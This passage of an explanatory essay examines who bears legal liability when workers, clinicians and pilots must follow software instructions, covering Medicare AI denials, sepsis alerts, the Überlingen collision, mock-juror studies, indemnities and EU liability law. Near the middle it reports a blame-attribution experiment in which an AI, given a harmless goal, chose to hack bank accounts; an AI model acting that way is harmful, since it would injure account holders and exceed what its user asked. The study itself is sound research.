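Regulators have tried to stop software from denying care on its own. According to Healthcare Dive, a US government rule finalised in April 2023 has required Medicare Advantage plans to follow traditional Medicare's coverage rules since 2024. Plans must consider each patient's medical history, the physician's recommendations and clinical notes, and a qualified health professional must review any denial on medical grounds. Guidance from February 2024 lets plans use an algorithm to predict how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, but they cannot end the care because of that prediction alone.

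California went further with SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025. It applies to insurers that use AI or other software to review whether care is medically necessary. The software must consider the patient's own circumstances and may not rely on group data alone. Only a physician or another qualified professional may deny, delay or change care on medical grounds.

A program that based its answer only on data from six million other patients would seem to break that rule. But SB 1120 probably does not protect patients like Lokken. A court that read the Medicare Act as Tunheim did would find that federal standards displace California's for Medicare Advantage plans. Employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves, instead of buying insurance, can often avoid state insurance laws under ERISA.

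Other states have adopted similar rules. Texas has barred automated systems from making denials, even in part, since September 2025. Since mid-2026, Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to personally review each denial made on medical grounds and use independent judgement.

These laws ensure that a clinician signs the denial, but a clinician can sign with almost no review of the case. Potter describes a lawsuit alleging that a system called PxDx let doctors at the insurer Cigna deny claims in batches, at about one a second. Cigna denies wrongdoing. A law could limit how many cases a reviewer handles in an hour, or forbid insurers to judge reviewers by how often they agree with the software. The second rule would more directly address targets like the alleged 1% target.

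A federal rule that took effect in January 2026 may make such problems easier to see. It requires Medicare Advantage insurers, among others, to give a specific reason when they refuse prior authorisation and to answer standard requests within seven days. They must also publish how often they deny requests and how often they reverse denials on appeal. These figures will not show how many unchallenged denials were wrong.

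The government has also begun to use AI in traditional Medicare, which seldom required prior approval. According to Potter, traditional Medicare handled fewer than 400,000 approval requests in 2023, compared with nearly 50 million in Medicare Advantage. In January 2026 the government started a pilot called WISeR in six states. Technology companies use AI to help review requests for certain treatments that Medicare considers prone to waste or fraud, such as skin substitutes and some nerve-stimulation implants. A licensed clinician must make any decision to refuse a request.

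Medicare pays these companies a share of the money they save it, adjusted for quality. If the share were 10%, a company would earn $800 by refusing an $8,000 implant and nothing by approving it. Doctors may treat patients without requesting approval, but a reviewer then examines the claim before Medicare pays, so doctors who rely on their own judgement risk not being paid.

### Nurses who must follow alerts

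Nurses often have less freedom than doctors to reject software's instructions. *When AI Overrules the Nurses Caring for You* (Lisa Bannon, Wall Street Journal, 2023) describes Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California. An alert flagged one of her patients for possible sepsis. Beebe thought it was wrong because the patient had leukaemia, which can produce similar blood results. The hospital's protocol required a blood test. Beebe could override the alert with a doctor's approval but said she would face discipline if she turned out to be wrong, so she drew the blood.

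Bannon also reports a survey of 1,042 nurses by National Nurses United, a union. About 24% said that an algorithm had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in patients' best interests. Of those nurses, 31% could not override it, 34% needed permission from a doctor or supervisor, and 17% could override it themselves. So about 7% of all the nurses surveyed had received such a prompt and could not override it. The union campaigns against some uses of AI in hospitals, and nurses with bad experiences may have been more likely to respond.

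Some of these alerts are wrong most of the time. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested a widely used sepsis program, made by the health-records company Epic, on more than 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan. The program missed two-thirds of the patients who had sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition, so a nurse who doubted every alert would usually have been right.

Requiring a response may still be reasonable. A blood test is cheap and fairly safe, while untreated sepsis can kill within days, so it may be worth testing eight patients to find one with sepsis. The case for a binding instruction is much weaker if the protocol also requires strong antibiotics or large amounts of fluid, which can harm patients who do not need them. It would be safer to require the test and leave treatment to clinicians.

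Alerts may also work well when clinicians can reject them. Adams and colleagues (2022) studied another sepsis program, TREWS, at five American hospitals. Clinicians evaluated each alert and could dismiss it. Among patients with sepsis whom the program had flagged, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower if a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. The study was not randomized, so busier wards or harder cases might account for some of the difference.

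Following an alert does not necessarily protect a nurse if the patient is harmed. Nurses hold their own licences and owe patients reasonable care, and a hospital is usually vicariously liable for its employees' negligence. The hospital may struggle to pass the cost on to the alert's supplier, because medical software contracts often hold the supplier harmless. A nurse who thinks an alert is wrong can record the reason and call a doctor, but on a busy ward the doctor may take longer to arrive than it takes to do the blood test.

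## Whether obeying excuses and departing condemns

A nurse may have to justify a decision to a patient's lawyer after either following a wrong alert or ignoring a right one. The defences differ in the two cases, and the nurse's employer will probably treat them differently too. In the table, an instruction is "right" if following it was the safer course in that case.

| | The instruction was right | The instruction was wrong |
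| --- | --- | --- |
| The person followed it | Usually no harm. If someone is hurt anyway, the victim has to show that the person carried it out carelessly. | Harm. The victim can sue the person if a careful person would have refused. The instructing party cannot complain of a breach, but may have an indemnity. |
| The person departed from it | Harm. The victim can use the ignored instruction as evidence of negligence. The instructing party can claim for breach or apply its sanction. | Usually no harm, so no victim. The instructing party may still apply its sanction. |

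If a driver injures a pedestrian while following a platform's instruction, the instruction is only one of the circumstances that determine whether the driver acted carefully. Doctors can be held responsible either for following instructions or for departing from them. *Wickline* suggests that a doctor who gives in to a payer without protest stays responsible, and *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* warns that doctors may be liable for ignoring AI advice once using it becomes part of the standard of care.

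People who depart from a wrong instruction may struggle to prove that it was wrong. If a driver turns back from a flooded track, there is no accident to show that the route was dangerous, and the platform records a late delivery.

### Following the owner's plans

A well-known rule in American construction law can excuse a contractor who followed the owner's plans. It comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Spearin* (1918). Spearin agreed to build a dry dock in a navy yard for a fixed price. The government's plans required him to rebuild a sewer that crossed the site, and specified its position, dimensions and materials. He did so, and the government accepted the work. But a connecting sewer contained a dam that neither side knew about, and the government had not told him what it knew about the area's drainage. Water backed up, burst the new sewer and flooded the site. Spearin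 refused to carry on unless the government took responsibility, and the government cancelled the contract.

The court ruled for Spearin, holding that a builder who must follow the owner's plans is not responsible for the consequences of defects in them. Spearin recovered his losses, including the $60,000 profit he would have made by finishing the dock.

The excuse has limits. A builder who agrees to a fixed price still bears the cost of unforeseen difficulties, such as subsiding soil, if the plans are not to blame. The builder must also prove strict adherence to the plans, as Barnes & Thornburg's *Construction Law Update, May 2018* (2018) points out. In *Erosion of the Spearin Doctrine of Implied Warranty*, Young says the rule is weakening as owners move away from the traditional arrangement of supplying a finished design for the builder to carry out.

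*Spearin* also concerns whether the builder or the owner bears a loss. It does not stop an injured stranger from suing the builder. A federal court called the *Spearin* cases "inapposite" when defendants relied on them in *In re All Maine Asbestos Litigation* (1984).

The reasoning in *Spearin* also fits instructions that a person cannot inspect. Spearin could read the plans, but they did not show the dam. A chicken grower who cannot examine the model behind a ventilation setting is even less able to find flaws in the setting, so *Spearin* would support a grower who blames a required setting for dead birds. The grower would have to persuade a court to apply a construction rule to farming, and would need records showing that the fans ran as instructed.

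The rule fits less well when a driver can leave the route by paying $200, because that driver is not bound to follow it as Spearin was bound to build the sewer. The platform could argue that the driver chose the flooded track to save $200. A company might therefore get nearly the same obedience by charging drivers who leave the route as by requiring them to stay on it, while giving them a weaker excuse if following it causes harm.

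### When the danger is obvious

A separate rule protects contractors from claims by injured strangers. In *Ryan v. Feeney & Sheehan Building Co.* (1924), New York's highest court held that builders may rely on the plans they have agreed to follow unless the defects are so obvious that an ordinarily careful builder would realise the work was dangerous. Builders do not have to repeat the engineer's calculations to be protected.

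When people are bound to follow a program's instructions, whether they can see what will happen if they obey matters more than whether they can inspect how the program reached its answer. The driver on the Broomway could see mud and water without understanding the mapping software. But if a program sends the wrong pesticide rate straight to a sprayer, the field may look normal. The farmer then has a good argument that the danger was hidden, unless a careful farmer would have checked the rate against the label.

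People can also overlook evidence that an algorithm is wrong. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, a faulty AI system labelled some patients as highly sensitive to a treatment. Physicians then treated patients and saw who recovered. The treatment worked equally well whatever the label, but the physicians gave it more often to patients labelled sensitive and judged it more effective for them. Most made the same mistake in a second experiment, in which the treatment did nothing for anyone.

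The test is whether an ordinarily careful person would have noticed the error, though a court looking at the recovery figures afterwards might call it obvious. A doctor who is sued could therefore use evidence that most doctors miss such errors. The patient might then have to prove that the hospital or the tool supplier was careless.

### The collision over Überlingen

Aviation has a rule that comes close to requiring strict obedience, and regulators tightened it after an accident. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo jet and a Tupolev passenger jet were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft and tells pilots to climb or descend. If both aircraft have it, the system coordinates its commands, telling one crew to climb and the other to descend.

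*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation bureau, reconstructs the last minute before the collision. A Swiss controller noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend 43 seconds before impact. Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed. The Tupolev's crew kept descending, although the copilot questioned this twice. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

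The Tupolev's crew departed from the machine's instruction because they were obeying a person's, and the rules did not make clear which took priority. AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008) quotes a spokesman for the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN body that sets aviation standards, as saying that the pilot in command had "full authority and full responsibility" for choosing how to avoid a collision. BFU found the regulations incomplete and partly contradictory.

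Three months after the accident, BFU recommended that pilots follow TCAS even against a controller's orders, "unless the situation is too dangerous to comply". In 2004 it added that pilots should never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to a TCAS command. According to Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, ICAO now agrees that TCAS takes priority over the controller.

This rule is sound mainly because each command is safe only if the other crew obeys theirs. If each crew independently did the opposite of its command one time in ten, the chance that exactly one would do so, sending both aircraft the same way, would be 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%. Even a pilot with a good reason to depart from a command could cause a collision, because the other crew would not know about it.

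The pilots also had no time to discuss the command. The BFU argued that checking it with the controller would defeat the purpose of the system. TCAS had better information than the controller, whose radar screen could not have shown the Boeing's descent until 16 seconds after the command. The command is also narrow. It concerns only climbing or descending, ends when the conflict is over, and has an exception for danger.

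Ladkin, a professor at the University of Bielefeld, objected to mandatory obedience in a letter to Flight International. He wrote that any compulsory manoeuvre "must be known to work", and that TCAS could fail in some conflicts involving three or more aircraft. A controller's verbal slip had led the Tupolev's crew to believe they were in such a conflict. The objection is serious, but an algorithm that sometimes fails may still do better than two crews improvising. It should be compared with what the pilots would otherwise have done, including in those rare conflicts.

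Delivery routes lack most of these features. A van that leaves its route does not endanger the vans that stay on theirs, and the driver can usually stop for a minute and may see water that the program has no data on. A sepsis alert is more like a TCAS instruction because delay can kill, but its value does not depend on other nurses obeying other alerts. The *Hill Harmony* test, under which a master may refuse an order for a good safety reason, therefore suits most binding instructions better than the TCAS rule does.

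### How mock jurors judge doctors who use AI

In a negligence case, jurors may have to decide whether following or rejecting an instruction was reasonable. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested such judgments with an invented case about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either a standard chemotherapy dose of 900 mg every three weeks or an unusual dose of 4,500 mg. Her doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed her.

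The patient was harmed in every version, so a doctor who accepted the advice had followed a wrong recommendation, and one who rejected it had departed from a right one. Each participant read one version and rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision. The researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults but analysed only 1,356 responses, mainly because many participants failed comprehension checks.

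Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

| Who rated the doctor | Accepted standard advice | Rejected standard advice | Accepted unusual advice | Rejected unusual advice |
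| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 3.87 | 5.09 | 4.55 |
| American adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 |
| German physicians, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.31 | about 6.1 | 5.79 |

All four groups gave the lowest rating to doctors who rejected standard advice. But those doctors had also given an unusual dose, so their disagreement with the AI may not fully explain the low rating. A better comparison is between doctors who gave the same standard dose. In 2020, Americans rated them 5.77 if the AI had recommended that dose and 4.55 if it had recommended the unusual one. Doctors who overruled the AI were rated 1.22 points lower for the same treatment. In 2023 the gap was 0.42 points. Experience with AI's mistakes might explain the change, but the newer experiment also used a somewhat different question and recruited people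 differently.

Experiments about radiologists suggest that departing from AI hurts a defendant more than following it helps. More than 1,300 people judged a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a chest abnormality, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). In the brain-bleed case, about 56% sided with the patient when no AI was involved. The share fell to 50% if the AI had also missed the bleed and rose to nearly 75% if the AI had found it.

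Agreeing with the AI therefore improved the radiologist's position by about six points, while disagreeing worsened it by almost 20. With roughly 130 people in each group, the six-point difference could easily be due to chance, but the larger difference is unlikely to be.

The mock jurors were more sympathetic to the radiologist when they were told the AI's error rates. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that the researchers told some of them that 1% of the scans the AI cleared showed an abnormality. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, this information reduced the share who sided with the patient from a half to a third. Other participants heard that half of the AI's positive findings were false alarms. Such figures could be just as useful to a nurse who ignored a sepsis alert, if the nurse can get them from the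 hospital or the tool supplier.

Blame also depends on how a person reaches a decision. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a study from March 2026 in which 282 people judged a radiologist who had rejected a correct AI finding. Nearly 75% found a breach of duty if the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it. That fell to 53% if the radiologist had also read it beforehand. But checking something twice takes time, which a driver on a tight schedule may not have.

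None of these experiments tested a binding instruction. The doctors were free to reject the advice, and the participants did not hear about any bonus, penalty or threat of dismissal. A juror might be more forgiving of a nurse who had to obey an alert, or might think a professional should have refused anyway. The participants also read short descriptions on their own, whereas real jurors hear experts from both sides and discuss the evidence.

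### Who absorbs the blame

Blame must also be divided between the person who carried out an instruction and the companies behind it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that blame often falls on the nearest human, even one who had little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, a person absorbs the blame, which protects the technological system and those who designed or managed it.

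Elish applies the idea to the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the operators concluded from misleading readings that there was too much water, so they shut off the backup pumps. Early headlines blamed human error. The operators made the accident worse, but the designers had given them a poor control room, and managers had ignored recurring problems with the plant's filters.

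Experiments give the idea some support. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), participants blamed the human more than the machine when the two shared control of a car and both made mistakes. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), Carro and Lagnado described an AI system that told a person to make money by hacking bank accounts. Participants rated the person's blame at 86.5 out of 100 and the AI's at 57.2. But hacking is an obvious crime, and nothing forced the person to do it, so the result is weak evidence of how people would judge a driver who follows a plausible route.

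In another experiment by Carro and Lagnado, a user gave an AI system a harmless goal and the AI chose to hack the accounts. Participants blamed the user less if they also heard about a developer who had skipped security tests. People may therefore need to see the company's part in an accident before they take it into account. A news report on the day of a crash often describes only the driver, while a jury may hear weeks of evidence about apps and scorecards.

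Even then, jurors may blame the machine, which cannot pay. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to divide fault for harm involving generative AI. About 36% of those included in this analysis gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. The researchers then told participants that an AI system cannot bear legal fault and asked them to divide the fault again among the victim, the user and the company that deployed the system.

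In 71 of the 97 responses that had blamed the AI, some of its share moved to the victim or the user. This count rests on the assumption that the company should absorb the AI's whole share. If everyone's share should instead grow in proportion, the count falls to 26 of 95. One participant had given the AI 15% and the victim 10%, then raised the victim's share to 25%. In a state that reduces damages by the victim's share of fault, that increase would cost the victim $15,000 on a $100,000 injury. The users in these cases had mostly given the AI its task, so the results might differ for people who take instructions from software.

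In the Amazon verdicts, juries made the company pay for most of the harm, which does not fit a simple version of Elish's argument. The law can also make an employer pay for an employee's share of the fault. In a Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues cite, a jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two shares, and the total of 64% passed the threshold at which the victim could collect all the damages from the employer.

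These verdicts are a limited test, however, because lawyers choose cases in which a company can pay. In several of them the driver was plainly careless, whereas Elish writes about people who had little control. A company that pays the victim may also recover the money from a smaller firm through an indemnity.

Some consequences fall on the individual no matter who pays the damages. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The safety driver, who was meant to take over in an emergency, later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but prosecutors did not charge Uber. After the Überlingen collision, investigators criticised Skyguide, the controller's employer, more widely than anyone else, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*. The controller had been working alone with a broken telephone system, and maintenance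 staff had switched off a visual warning. Code7700 reports that the press hounded him and that a victim's father later murdered him.

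## Disclaimers, indemnities and the law that limits them

A court may order a platform to pay for an injury, but the platform often already has a contract that requires someone else to cover the cost. These contracts usually form a chain in which the tool supplier disclaims responsibility for its software, the party giving instructions gets an indemnity from the party following them, and the party following them buys insurance.

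### What the clauses say

*The HR Software Loophole* (Tippett, 2026) reprints part of a contract for Kronos (now UKG) to supply timekeeping software to Aegis, which runs assisted-living homes. Under the contract, the service is "not guaranteed to be error-free or uninterrupted". With a few exceptions, the contract limits Kronos's liability to the fees Aegis paid in the previous twelve months, and it excludes indirect losses such as lost profits.

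Aegis also had to "hold harmless" Kronos against employment claims arising from Aegis's "configuration of the Services". If Aegis chose a setting that underpaid its staff and they sued Kronos, Aegis would have to cover Kronos's losses.

Medical software has similar terms. AgileMD's *Terms of Service* make users "solely responsible" for verifying medical information and making clinical decisions. Under ClinicallyAI's *Terms of Service*, the customer accepts "full responsibility" for having a licensed clinician review the AI's output before it enters a patient's record.

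Under these terms, the supplier relies on the user's judgement as the safeguard, which works only if the user is free to reject what the software produces. That is a reasonable assumption for a doctor reading a draft note, but not for a nurse whose hospital takes that judgement away by requiring a response to every alert.

Some disclaimers exclude most of the work the customer bought the software for. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, a study of official guidance on AI note-taking in health care, describes a warning from Ontario about suppliers that disclaim use in "high-risk contexts", which usually include health care.

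Large buyers can negotiate contract terms, and Mello, in *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, advises health systems to ask developers for an indemnity, adequate insurance and the removal of disclaimers. A doctor in a small practice has less bargaining power, and Physicians Practice (2026) points out that in most American states the physician remains responsible for any AI recommendation that reaches patient care.

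### A $10 million injury

In a hypothetical example, a platform's routing program sends a van into a pedestrian street, where it hits someone and causes $10 million of harm. The driver works for a contractor that has $1 million of insurance and $200,000 in assets. The contractor has promised to indemnify the platform in full.

If only the contractor is liable, the victim collects $1.2 million and goes without the other $8.8 million. The platform pays nothing.

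If the platform is liable too, the victim receives the full $10 million. The platform can then demand all of it back from the contractor, but it will get at most $1.2 million, so it bears at least $8.8 million of the loss.

The platform might also try to recover money from the tool supplier. If their contract has a cap like Kronos's, and the platform paid $0.3 million in fees last year, it can recover at most that amount. The supplier then bears the smallest share of the loss, even though it probably knows the program best.

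A hospital that takes an indemnity from a software developer runs the same risk as the platform. Most investment in health-care AI goes to start-ups, according to Physicians Practice. A start-up could promise a hospital a full indemnity and then go bankrupt after the first large claim.

### Who has to be liable for the software to improve

Suppose the platform's contractors cause one such injury every two years, and the platform could prevent all these injuries by spending $3 million a year on better map data. The injuries cost an average of $5 million a year, so the data is worth buying. The contractors cannot fix the problem because they don't run the program.

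Defenders of contractual freedom argue that the platform will buy the data even if no court can make it pay a victim, because contractors who bear the risk pay more for insurance and charge more for their work. If they bore the full $5 million a year and raised their prices to match, the platform would save $2 million by buying the data. On this view, the parties should be free to assign the risk to whoever can insure it at the lowest cost. A supplier that earns $0.3 million a year from a customer could hardly offer unlimited cover at that price.

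This works only for losses the contractors will really have to pay. In the example, they can pay $1.2 million every two years, so they would add at most $0.6 million a year to their prices. The platform would rather pay that than spend $3 million. The remaining $4.4 million a year falls on victims, who have no say in the price of deliveries.

| Who is liable to the victim (invented numbers) | Platform's injury costs per year | Extra it pays contractors | Does it buy the data for $3 million? |
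| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only a contractor with $1.2 million | $0 | $0.6 million | No |
| Only a contractor with $10 million of insurance | $0 | $5 million | Yes |
| The platform and a contractor with $1.2 million | $4.4 million | $0.6 million | Yes |

The table assumes that contractors know the risk and can raise their prices. A small firm with one customer may be able to do neither. If contractors don't raise their prices, the platform buys the data only in the last case, where it still faces $4.4 million a year in injury costs. Requiring contractors to carry more insurance would get more victims paid, but making the platform liable would more reliably get the software fixed.

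An indemnity from the contractor can undo this. If the platform is liable but the contractor has $10 million of insurance to cover the indemnity, the platform recovers everything it pays, and its reason to buy the data once again depends on what contractors charge. A cap on the tool supplier's liability to the platform is less worrying, because the platform bears the remaining loss and can often demand better software or change supplier.

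### Why workplace-software suppliers rarely pay

Tippett finds that American suppliers of workplace software have escaped almost all liability for the harm it does to employees. In 2021 a ransomware attack shut down Kronos's timekeeping service for six weeks. Employers had to estimate wages, and many workers sued them over missing pay. Workers also sued UKG, the company behind Kronos, which settled for $5 million. The settlement covered expenses such as bank fees and up to four hours of lost time, but not unpaid wages.

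Workers can seldom use federal wage law against a software supplier, because the law applies to employers and the supplier usually neither hires nor supervises them. Discrimination law, however, also covers an employer's "agents", which can include a company that makes hiring decisions for the employer. *Mobley v. Workday*, an ongoing case about hiring software, could make some suppliers liable as agents.

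An employer that has paid damages to its workers will often struggle to get *contribution*, a payment towards those damages from someone else who helped cause the harm. In 1981 the US Supreme Court refused to let Northwest Airlines recover part of an equal-pay award from a union. It reasoned that Congress had passed the laws to protect employees and had not given employers such a claim. Appeal courts have since said the same about federal wage law.

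The employer can still sue for breach of contract, but courts routinely enforce the caps. Mercury Air had paid $1.6 million to settle a dispute over meal and rest breaks, and it claimed that Kronos had set up the software incorrectly. The court held Mercury to a clause limiting its remedies to repairs, replacements or repeated services, because both companies were "sophisticated business entities". Kronos may not have been at fault. It said it had told Mercury that the break settings were not configured and had offered to configure them.

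Aegis sued over the ransomware attack and argued that Kronos had been grossly negligent, which can defeat a cap on liability. The court treated this as a separate negligence claim and dismissed it under the *economic loss rule*, which generally bars negligence claims for purely financial losses. Aegis was left with credits towards its software bill.

*Veritas v. ADP* shows that a different contract can change the result. The payroll company ADP had given a staffing agency incomplete advice about overtime, and its software raised no warning in five years. Their contract made each side responsible for its own share of the wrongdoing. The agency sought about $1.5 million, and the judge let a jury decide part of the claim.

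Tippett argues that suppliers have little reason to prevent violations if they never pay for them. That is plausible, although the evidence comes from court decisions, not from a comparison of software quality. A supplier may also lose customers if its product gets them sued.

The economic loss rule does not bar claims for physical injury, so it would not stop the pedestrian in the example from suing the maker of the routing program, and the supplier's cap would not usually apply. But Mello notes that American courts may not treat AI as a product, and that it is unclear whether developers owe patients a duty of care when a clinician makes the final decision. A supplier that knows a hospital requires nurses to follow its alerts has a weaker argument that the nurse made the decision.

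### Terms that courts refuse to enforce

Consumers have the strongest protection against unfair terms. Under the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015, an unfair term does not bind a consumer, and a business cannot exclude its liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. EU law has similar rules. These protections can help a motorist with a telematics policy, but not usually a driver or farmer who signed a contract to earn a living.

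British businesses have to rely mainly on the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977. The Act prevents a business from excluding liability for death or injury caused by negligence, and requires other exclusions of liability for negligence to be reasonable.

Two decisions from the 1980s show that the effect of a liability term can depend heavily on who suffered the loss. Both concerned the same standard term for hiring out an excavator with a driver. It made the customer responsible for the driver's mistakes, even though the hire company had chosen and employed the driver.

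In *Phillips Products v Hyland*, the driver damaged the customer's own building. The Court of Appeal found the term unreasonable in that case, partly because the customer had little control over how the driver worked. A delivery firm could make a similar argument if following a required route wrecked its van.

In *Thompson v T Lohan*, the driver's negligence killed a man, and his widow recovered damages from the hire company. The Court of Appeal let the company recover that money from its customer under a term of their contract. The Act did not prevent this, because the term did not affect the widow's claim and only determined which company would pay. A platform could use the same reasoning to defend an indemnity from a delivery firm.

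Some laws give small businesses more protection. Since November 2023, companies in Australia have risked fines for unfair terms in standard contracts with businesses that have fewer than 100 employees or a turnover below A$10 million. Most American states refuse to enforce a term that makes a trucking company indemnify a customer for the customer's own negligence. Whether that helps a parcel-delivery firm depends on how the state defines a trucking contract.

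American courts can also refuse to enforce a cap if the company was grossly negligent. In *Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992), a fire-alarm company failed to report a fire in a New York building. Its contract limited damages to $250 or 10% of the annual fee. New York's highest court let the claim for gross negligence proceed, noting how much the public depends on fire alarms. Tippett thinks courts should treat software that calculates wages similarly.

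### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), gives injured people a claim that a supplier's disclaimer cannot remove. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date that a correction moved by one day. A 1985 directive still covers earlier products. It may be hard to say which directive applies to an app that was in use before that date but had a major update after it.

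The new directive defines software as a product. According to *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024), this includes AI systems and software that customers use online. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. If the defect causes harm, the manufacturer is liable, and the victim does not have to prove negligence. A company that develops a product for its own use also counts as a manufacturer, so a platform may be liable for a routing program it wrote itself.

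Any natural person (a human being, not a company) can claim, whether or not they signed a contract. An insurer that has paid a victim may be able to take over the claim. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU.

Victims still have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but the directive makes this easier. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and the court must presume a defect if the company refuses. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the victim shows that one is likely but faces excessive difficulty proving it, for example because the software is too complex.

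A company cannot use a contract to limit or exclude what it owes an injured person. A driver's carelessness does not reduce what the company owes an injured pedestrian, but a court may reduce the driver's own compensation if the driver was partly at fault, for instance by following an obviously dangerous route.

Companies can still divide the cost among themselves. The directive leaves most claims between them to national law, but it specifically upholds a manufacturer's agreement not to recover money from a small firm that supplied a defective software component. The victim can still claim against the small firm.

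### Losses the directive leaves out

The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), some property damage, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for work. Victims can recover lost income only if it results from one of these.

| What happens after a defective instruction | Can the person claim under the directive? |
| --- | --- |
| A driver breaks a leg and cannot work for six months | Yes, including the lost income |
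| A driver loses work because of a wrong score | No |
| The tide ruins a driver's own car, which the family also uses | Yes |
| The tide ruins a driver's own van, used only for deliveries | No |
| Too much pesticide kills a farmer's crop | No |
| The same pesticide kills a neighbour's garden | Yes |

These limits reflect the directive's aim of protecting consumers and other natural persons. Lawmakers generally expect businesses to insure their property and negotiate their contracts. They are also wary of making manufacturers liable for purely financial losses, because one software error could affect the income of thousands of people. But many drivers and farmers have little power to negotiate, and their most likely losses are a van, a crop or an income. Other laws may help them, but the supplier's disclaimer may limit any claim they bring under their contracts.

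In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, potentially including claims for losses that the Product Liability Directive leaves out. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for AI liability rules again in October 2026. Arba Kokalari, a leading centre-right member, replied that the EU's AI Act was already a full rulebook. But that Act mainly regulates how companies build and use AI, and does not set up a system to compensate victims.

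Member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring the Product Liability Directive into national law. People generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company, so victims in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on its older law for a while.

### When the insurance excludes AI

The chain relies on the instructed party's insurance, but some insurers have started to exclude claims involving AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for policies such as professional liability cover, which applies to claims connected with any use of AI.

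*Navigating AI in Mental Health Care and Psychotherapy* advises clinicians to check their professional liability policies for such exclusions. Firms that spray crops or run warehouses should check their general liability policies too. Verisk's wording affects delivery firms less, because general liability policies usually leave road accidents to motor insurance.

An insurance exclusion for generative AI might not apply to a route from a conventional routing program, but could apply if a chatbot passed on that route. The instructed party may not know which kind of software produced an instruction, so it cannot easily tell its insurer or judge whether it is covered.

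If an exclusion removed the contractor's $1 million of insurance cover in the earlier example, and only the contractor was liable, the victim would collect $0.2 million instead of $1.2 million. If the platform was liable too, the victim would still receive the full $10 million, but the platform could recover at most $0.2 million through the indemnity. The contractor would still owe the platform the full amount without insurance, and would probably go bankrupt.

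## Data-protection law on automated decisions

Contract and negligence law mostly determine who pays after an instruction has caused harm. European Union data-protection law restricts how companies may make some decisions in the first place, mainly through Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 fits binding instructions badly because it protects people from decisions that software makes about them, whereas a route or a dose is an instruction for someone to follow.

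### What Article 22 covers

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a *solely automated decision*, one made without meaningful human involvement, if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. In August 2026 the Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million for breaking this rule. *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the fine is the second largest in the GDPR's history. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers from 2018 to 2022 over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently closed their accounts if the ratings stayed low. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, and the Dutch authority handled it because Uber's European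 head office is in Amsterdam. Uber has stopped the practice and has appealed.

Closing an account is plainly a decision about the driver, and it ends a contract and an income. Other cases are harder because a company can split a decision into steps. *SCHUFA* (2023) concerned a German bank that refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from the credit agency SCHUFA. The agency argued that it had only supplied a number and the bank had made the decision. The EU Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an Article 22 decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when making, carrying out or ending a contract.

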